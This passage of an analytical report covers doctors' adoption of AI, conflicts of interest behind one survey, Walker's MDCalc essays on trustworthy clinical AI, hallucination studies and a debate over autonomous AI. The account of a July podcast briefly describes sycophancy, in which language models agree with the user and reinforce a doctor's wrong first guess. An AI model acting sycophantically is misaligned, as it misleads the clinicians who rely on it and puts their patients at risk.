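Two larger surveys from the following months found fewer AI users. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) had 1,692 respondents, and its headline figure of 81% counts "awareness or use". The association listed 17 uses of AI and asked doctors which they had incorporated into their practice. Of the 1,342 who answered, 72% chose at least one. The other nine percentage points came from doctors who weren't sure which AI uses their practice offered.

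Doximity's *State of AI in Medicine* (2026) found that 63% of the doctors surveyed between November 2025 and January 2026 were using AI in their practice. Of those users, 74% used it at least daily, or about 47% of everyone surveyed. That 47% is the figure most comparable to Offcall's 67%. Doximity surveyed only its own members, in 15 specialties that did not include emergency medicine, and it warns that the results may not apply to all physicians.

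Two more surveys support the same conclusion. Medical Economics' *How physicians are really using AI in 2025* (2025) covers a HealthLink Dimensions survey in which 41% of physicians used no AI tools. Becker's ASC Review's *The uneasy truce between physicians and AI in 2026* (2026) summarises a Doximity report on pay in which 66% used AI daily or weekly for clinical or administrative work.

| Survey | Any use | At least weekly | Daily |
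|---|---|---|---|
| Offcall, October 2025 | 97% | 89% | 67% |
| HealthLink Dimensions, 2025 | 59% | – | – |
| Doximity, November 2025–January 2026 | 63% | – | About 47% |
| American Medical Association, January–February 2026 | 72% | – | – |
| Doximity pay report, 2026 | – | 66% | – |

The way Offcall recruited respondents is the most likely explanation for why only 3% of them never used AI. Differences in wording account for some of the spread between surveys, but they are unlikely to explain a figure that low. The American Medical Association gave doctors a list of 17 uses, which should have reminded them of tools they might otherwise forget, yet it found fewer users than Offcall did. Timing doesn't explain it either, because use was rising quickly, from 47% to 63% between Doximity's two rounds, so the later surveys should have found more users than Offcall.

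Larger surveys support Offcall's broader findings better. In the American Medical Association's survey, 85% of doctors wanted to be consulted about AI or to take responsibility for adopting it. Only 8% of Doximity's respondents said their institution's process for making decisions about AI was clear. But doctors in the larger surveys were more ambivalent about the technology itself than Offcall's respondents were. The association found that 76% saw an advantage for patient care, but 40% were as concerned as they were excited.

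### The ties to Abridge

Abridge has a commercial interest in what doctors think of AI scribes, and it has two financial links to Offcall. Rao, its chief executive, invested in Offcall, though the funding announcement does not give the size of the stake. Abridge has also sponsored the podcast, including the September 2025 episode with Habboushe and the one in which Walker presented the survey, Offcall's *What Doctors Really Think About AI* (2025). A month before that, the newsletter featured a discussion between Rao and Walker about whether AI would replace doctors.

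Listeners could see in the show notes that Abridge was the sponsor. The articles about the survey in Fierce Healthcare and Today's Hospitalist mention neither the sponsorship nor the investment, although Fierce Healthcare lists Abridge among the top tools.

There is no sign that these ties changed the results. Abridge finished far behind OpenEvidence, and doctors in the other surveys also wanted help with paperwork. In Doximity's survey, 79% were interested in using AI for voice-based notes. But Offcall chose the questions and decided which answers to promote. A company that sells scribes to hospitals benefits from a finding that doctors want scribes and think their employers are too slow.

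Offcall has had a similar relationship with Evidently, whose software reads a patient's whole medical record to help doctors make decisions. In November 2025 the newsletter promoted a podcast interview with an Evidently executive under the title *Inside Evidently, a Leading AI Tool That Physicians Love And Trust*. In 2026 Evidently supported an Offcall webinar, led by Walker and others, that taught 550 physicians how to evaluate AI tools.

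## How did Walker come to write about medical AI, and what do the essays argue?

Walker became "obsessed" with ChatGPT when it launched in late 2022 and showed it to everyone at work, he said on the podcast of Memora Health, a health technology company. ChatGPT also scared him a little, because he could imagine it helping his colleagues and harming patients. He and some doctors he had met on LinkedIn wrote down what they wanted the technology to become in a shared Google document.

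Their work became the Physicians' Charter for Responsible AI, which came out in August 2023. Its ten rules draw on the four principles of medical ethics (respect patients' choices, do good, avoid harm and be fair). Doctors from several specialties wrote its chapters. The charter calls for AI that is safe, accurate and fair. Walker also wanted to protect the relationship between patient and doctor.

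Accounts of who wrote the charter differ. Walker's biography at Fierce Pharma Week credits him with having "created" it, while Outcomes Rocket mentions only his "involvement in crafting" it. MDCalc's *Who's Responsible When AI Gets It Wrong?* traces the project to a LinkedIn post and to Habboushe's worry about what would happen if the technology went wrong. Walker describes a group effort, so it is safer to say he co-wrote the charter.

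For the next few years Walker made his case mostly in talks and interviews. By July 2026 he was MDCalc's Head of AI. The company had started a podcast, *MDAware*, that May, with Habboushe and Siddique as its first hosts. Walker hosted an episode on 1 July with Sarah Gebauer, an anesthesiologist who had contributed to the charter and evaluated AI for the research organisation RAND.

Walker and Gebauer reviewed how the charter had aged. Gebauer thought the US legal definition of anonymous health data might no longer be good enough, because AI can often identify the patients. Walker raised sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the user, which could reinforce a doctor's wrong first guess. They agreed that the charter needed a new version to cover chains of AI agents, models whose data are hard to trace, and tools that patients use without a doctor.

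Walker's essays began in August 2026 as part of a series on MDCalc's blog, "The Future of Clinical Decision Support". He wrote five of the first 14. MDCalc publishes the essays, employs Walker and builds its own clinical AI tools. It has a commercial interest in the argument that AI must show its evidence, because doctors who accept it have a reason to choose a company known for citing studies.

### Why a confident error gets past a doctor

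In *Medicine Was Never Clean* (7 August), Walker writes that doctors once expected evidence-based medicine to end uncertainty, but it instead gave them better ways to measure and describe it. He thinks people are now making the same mistake about AI.

His argument starts with the poor information doctors already work with. A blood test for heart damage comes back borderline. A radiologist reports a "possible infiltrate" on a chest X-ray. A monitor shows a dangerous heart rhythm, but the patient has a tremor and is sitting up reading a book. The relevant risk score comes from a study of 43-year-old men, but the patient is an 81-year-old woman with nine other illnesses. Walker says filtering such information is a doctor's job.

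Doctors can do this, he argues, because they can usually see the uncertainty. They can see that a result is borderline, that a radiologist's wording is cautious, and which patients a score's original paper covered. Generative AI doesn't show these signs of doubt. It writes in the confident style of a senior doctor whether it is drawing on a large randomised trial or a handful of case reports, even when it is wrong.

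Walker wants doctors to be able to check what any AI answer is based on, how strong that evidence is and where it doesn't apply, but he doesn't ask for AI to be perfect.

The contrast between old and new tools is too simple, though. The heart monitor in Walker's example doesn't show any uncertainty, and the doctor catches its mistake by looking at the patient. MDCalc's calculators don't always show their uncertainty either, as Morgenstern complained.

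A better explanation is that doctors catch errors when they have something to check an answer against. But they often ask an AI tool a question because they don't know the answer, so they may have nothing to compare its reply with. Walker makes a similar point when he writes that some AI errors are invisible unless the doctor already knows the answer.

"Fluent Isn't Correct", Habboushe's contribution to the series on MDCalc's blog, opens with an example of how people can also be fluent and wrong. A trainee reports that a 65-year-old man with a head injury needs no scan under the Canadian CT Head Rule, but the rule treats anyone 65 or over as high risk. A supervisor can show the error in seconds because the rule is public and short.

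### Five requirements, and the comparison with surgery

In *The Trust Layer* (15 August), Walker turns to what would make clinical AI trustworthy. He describes colleagues who have sat through sales demonstrations by companies that couldn't explain their training data. Others heard that a tool was "validated", then found that its developers had run the study themselves or that it covered 17 patients. He lists five requirements:

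- Doctors can trace and grade the evidence, including who validated the tool and against what.
- Answers vary with the patient when that is clinically appropriate, and otherwise stay the same.
- The tool makes its uncertainty plain, as a good specialist does when a case goes beyond what is known.
- Someone is accountable, and people can find the error when something goes wrong.
- Doctors can inspect the reasoning and trace a conclusion they dispute.

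The second requirement is the easiest to test. For example, a child's drug dose should change with the child's weight, but not with how the doctor words the question. Most of the others concern openness rather than accuracy, so a tool could show its evidence and reasoning clearly and still often be wrong.

Walker compares these safeguards to the sterile field, the germ-free area around an operation. Before sterile fields, surgeons could remove a tumour, but the patient might die of infection two weeks later. He argues that sterile technique allowed surgery to spread rather than slowing it down. He makes the same point about blood typing before transfusions and refrigeration for vaccines.

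The comparison shows that a technically impressive tool can still be unsafe, but it describes less well what the five requirements would do. Sterile instruments prevent infection even if the patient and half the staff know nothing about germs. A statement of uncertainty prevents harm only if a busy doctor reads it and makes a better decision, and an audit trail often helps only after the harm is done. Blood typing is closer to what Walker wants, because it checks each match before the transfusion.

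History also complicates his claim about trust, because doctors can reject a safeguard even when it works well. Walker names Ignaz Semmelweis alongside Joseph Lister as a doctor who changed what counted as acceptable surgery. Semmelweis showed in Vienna in 1847 that handwashing sharply reduced deaths among new mothers, yet many colleagues rejected the idea for years.

Clinicians haven't waited for the safeguards before using AI. Between January 2024 and June 2026, more than 950,000 US clinicians sent OpenEvidence over 270 million queries, according to a JAMA study described in Common Sense Family Doctor's *How are clinicians utilizing AI to answer medical questions?* (2026). Just over half of the queries concerned a decision about a specific patient. Walker's claim that AI stalls without trust fits hospitals better than individual doctors, since hospitals have to settle who is liable before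 they buy a system. The study didn't measure whether the answers were right or helped patients, so heavy use doesn't prove the safeguards are unnecessary.

### Alarms, an ankle and a worried father

Walker's later essays are about tools that prompt doctors to do too much. "The Future of Clinical Decision Support Is Silence" (19 September) opens in an emergency department where an alarm blares "Mary Had a Little Lamb" every few minutes between two and four in the morning. He argues that medicine has ignored the lesson of such alarms for 20 years and that the stakes are now higher.

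The evidence on alarms supports him. The Lown Institute's *Sound the alarm* reports that an estimated 85% to 99% of alarms need no clinical action, and that hospital bed alarms don't reduce falls. An AI tool that commented on every patient could add the kind of noise that Kaiser used nurses to filter out.

In "Leave Some Stones Unturned" (2 October), Walker describes hurting his left ankle when he missed a step while hiking outside Lisbon. Every AI tool he showed it to recommended an X-ray, but he didn't get one. He had used a sprained ankle to make much the same point in his January 2025 interview.

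Emergency doctors have a well-known rule for this injury. Under MDCalc's *Ottawa Ankle Rule*, a patient with ankle pain needs an ankle X-ray if either of these is true:

- Pressing on the tip or the rear 6 cm of the bony bump on either side of the ankle is painful.
- The patient could not take four steps right after the injury and still can't in the emergency department.

Similar checks on two bones in the foot determine whether the foot needs an X-ray. A patient who meets none of the criteria can go without one, even if the ankle looks very swollen.

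The 1993 study that refined and tested the rule found that it caught every fracture and could have reduced ankle X-rays by 34%, according to JournalFeed's *Why We Use the Ottawa Ankle Rule* (2017). But *Evaluating the Patient with an Ankle or Foot Injury* puts its specificity at around 30% to 40%, so it clears only about a third of the patients with no fracture.

Suppose 1,000 people hurt an ankle and 150 have a fracture, slightly above the rate in Walling's *Ottawa Rules Simplify the Management of Ankle Injuries* (2003). If the rule catches every fracture and has a specificity of 35%, it spares about 300 people an X-ray. Only about one in five of the other 700 has a fracture. MDCalc therefore notes that many experts treat the rule as "one directional", meaning that passing it is a firm reason to skip an X-ray, but a patient who fails it may not need one.

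If Walker could walk four steps and had no tenderness in those places, the rule would have advised against the X-ray that all the AI tools recommended. An X-ray is still a reasonable default when software can't rule out a fracture, and software looking at a photograph can't press on a bone. A better tool would ask the patient to press on those spots and try to walk. Walker could also use his emergency medicine training to examine himself, and his one case is little evidence of how often AI tools recommend needless scans.

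"Don't Just Do Something" (31 October) is about a teenage girl who has neck pain after a minor car crash. She meets all five low-risk criteria of NEXUS, a rule for neck injuries, so she doesn't need a scan. Then her father arrives, loud and angry, and mentions that he is a lawyer. This gives the doctor a nonmedical reason to order a scan. AI doesn't cause this pressure, but an AI tool that recommended imaging to be safe would make it harder to resist.

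### How often the tools are wrong

Walker's first two essays give no error rates, but researchers have measured some. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, Asgari and colleagues (2025) had clinicians check 450 AI-drafted notes against transcripts of the visits. They found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences in the notes. The notes averaged 29 sentences, so that is about two hallucinations for every five notes. They also found that 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts had information the AI should have included but left out. Omissions may be harder to spot, because a doctor reading the note has to remember what is missing.

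A medical answer tool can also go wrong by inventing a study. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) checked all 4,979 citations that OpenEvidence gave in response to 150 prompts. They confirmed no fabricated references and found attribution errors in three abstracts. That is strong evidence against the old complaint that AI makes up its sources. But they didn't check whether the papers supported the answers. A real paper that doesn't support a claim could mislead a doctor more easily than a fake one, because a quick search would show that the paper exists.

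OpenEvidence had also begun to address Walker's main complaint four weeks before he published it. On 10 July 2026, OpenEvidence (2026) announced EvidenceGrade, which rates the published evidence behind each answer from A (strong) to D (minimal). The company acknowledged that AI systems obscure differences in quality when they summarise several sources. According to HIT Consultant (2026), the feature automates GRADE, a framework that the World Health Organization and many guideline writers use to judge the certainty of evidence.

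So the most widely used tool of this kind no longer presents strong and weak evidence in the same way. A doctor who sees a D gets the warning Walker wanted. The grade shows how strong the evidence is, but it may not show where the evidence doesn't apply, which Walker also asked about. An excellent trial in middle-aged men could get an A and still be a poor guide to treating the 81-year-old woman in his essay. OpenEvidence also grades its own answers, much as MDCalc rates its own calculators.

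In November 2026 MDCalc announced a partnership with AMBOSS, a medical reference company, to cross-check clinical AI. It warned that language models can make serious mistakes on seemingly simple tasks, such as calculating a risk score. MDCalc's solution is to have a calculator do the arithmetic, which is sensible and also gives MDCalc a place in other companies' AI products.

### The case for leaving the doctor out

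Walker assumes that a doctor will check what the AI produces. Within days of *The Trust Layer*, JAMA published an argument that this check may soon make care worse. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) argue that generative AI already matches or beats doctors at five tasks: questioning patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment by guidelines and managing chronic disease. They expect AI to be ready to do some of these tasks alone by 2030. The other two authors are the investor Vinod Khosla and his son Neal.

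Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes the evidence they cite. OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for 20 doctors who reviewed 302 of them. On 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system was right about four times as often as doctors, though the doctors had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. In a randomised trial, patients with type 2 diabetes who used a voice assistant to adjust their insulin reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, against more than 56 with standard care. The insulin trial is the most persuasive because it involved real patients, but adjusting one drug towards a target is a narrow task. However, most of these studies used weaker models than those of late 2026.

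The claim about teamwork rests mainly on a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments. Working together improved results when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person made results worse than the AI's alone. A doctor helps only if they can tell which of the AI's answers are wrong. For example, if an AI gets 90 cases out of 100 right and a doctor overrules it in 15, fixing five errors but spoiling ten correct answers, the total falls to 85.

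This is awkward for Walker, because he argues in his first essay that doctors can't reliably spot a confident AI error. Taken alone, that is a reason to doubt the value of the check. He would have to reply that doctors will overrule AI more wisely once it shows its evidence and uncertainty. The meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), offers little support for this. It found no significant benefit from showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer. However, most of the experiments were not medical, and Walker is asking for more than a confidence score.

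Emanuel and colleagues also argue that doctors' skills will decline as they rely on AI, which would widen the gap. In MDCalc's series on 29 August, Siddique shares this worry but concludes that decision support should build doctors' expertise. She complains that no AI company publishes figures on how good its users become.

The JAMA authors stand to gain if regulators stop requiring a doctor's involvement, just as MDCalc stands to gain if doctors stay in charge. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI primary care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. Emanuel is a venture partner at a firm that invests in health care, according to The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*.

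MDCalc published a reply in its series on 11 October, "Let's Get Real About Replacing Physicians", by the physician Lukasz Kowalczyk. He takes the JAMA argument seriously but says it doesn't address what replacing a doctor means. A doctor also carries legal responsibility for mistakes. Kowalczyk argues that nobody can count the savings from removing doctors while leaving the cost of liability to someone else.

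Emanuel told Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) that AI will inevitably make mistakes, and that liability and payment still have to be settled before it can spread widely. Kowalczyk's objection is therefore a good reason to delay autonomous AI, but it doesn't show that doctors give better care. If AI proved safer, insurers and courts could find a way to assign blame.

Ranji goes further in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, a reply from outside MDCalc. Most of the JAMA evidence measures steps in care, such as reaching a diagnosis, and he points out that improving them doesn't always make patients healthier. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where an AI decision-support system improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans but didn't reduce treatment failure. The trial tested AI as an aid to clinicians, so it can't show how AI would do alone. The result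 is at least as much of a warning for Walker, who wants doctors and AI to work together.
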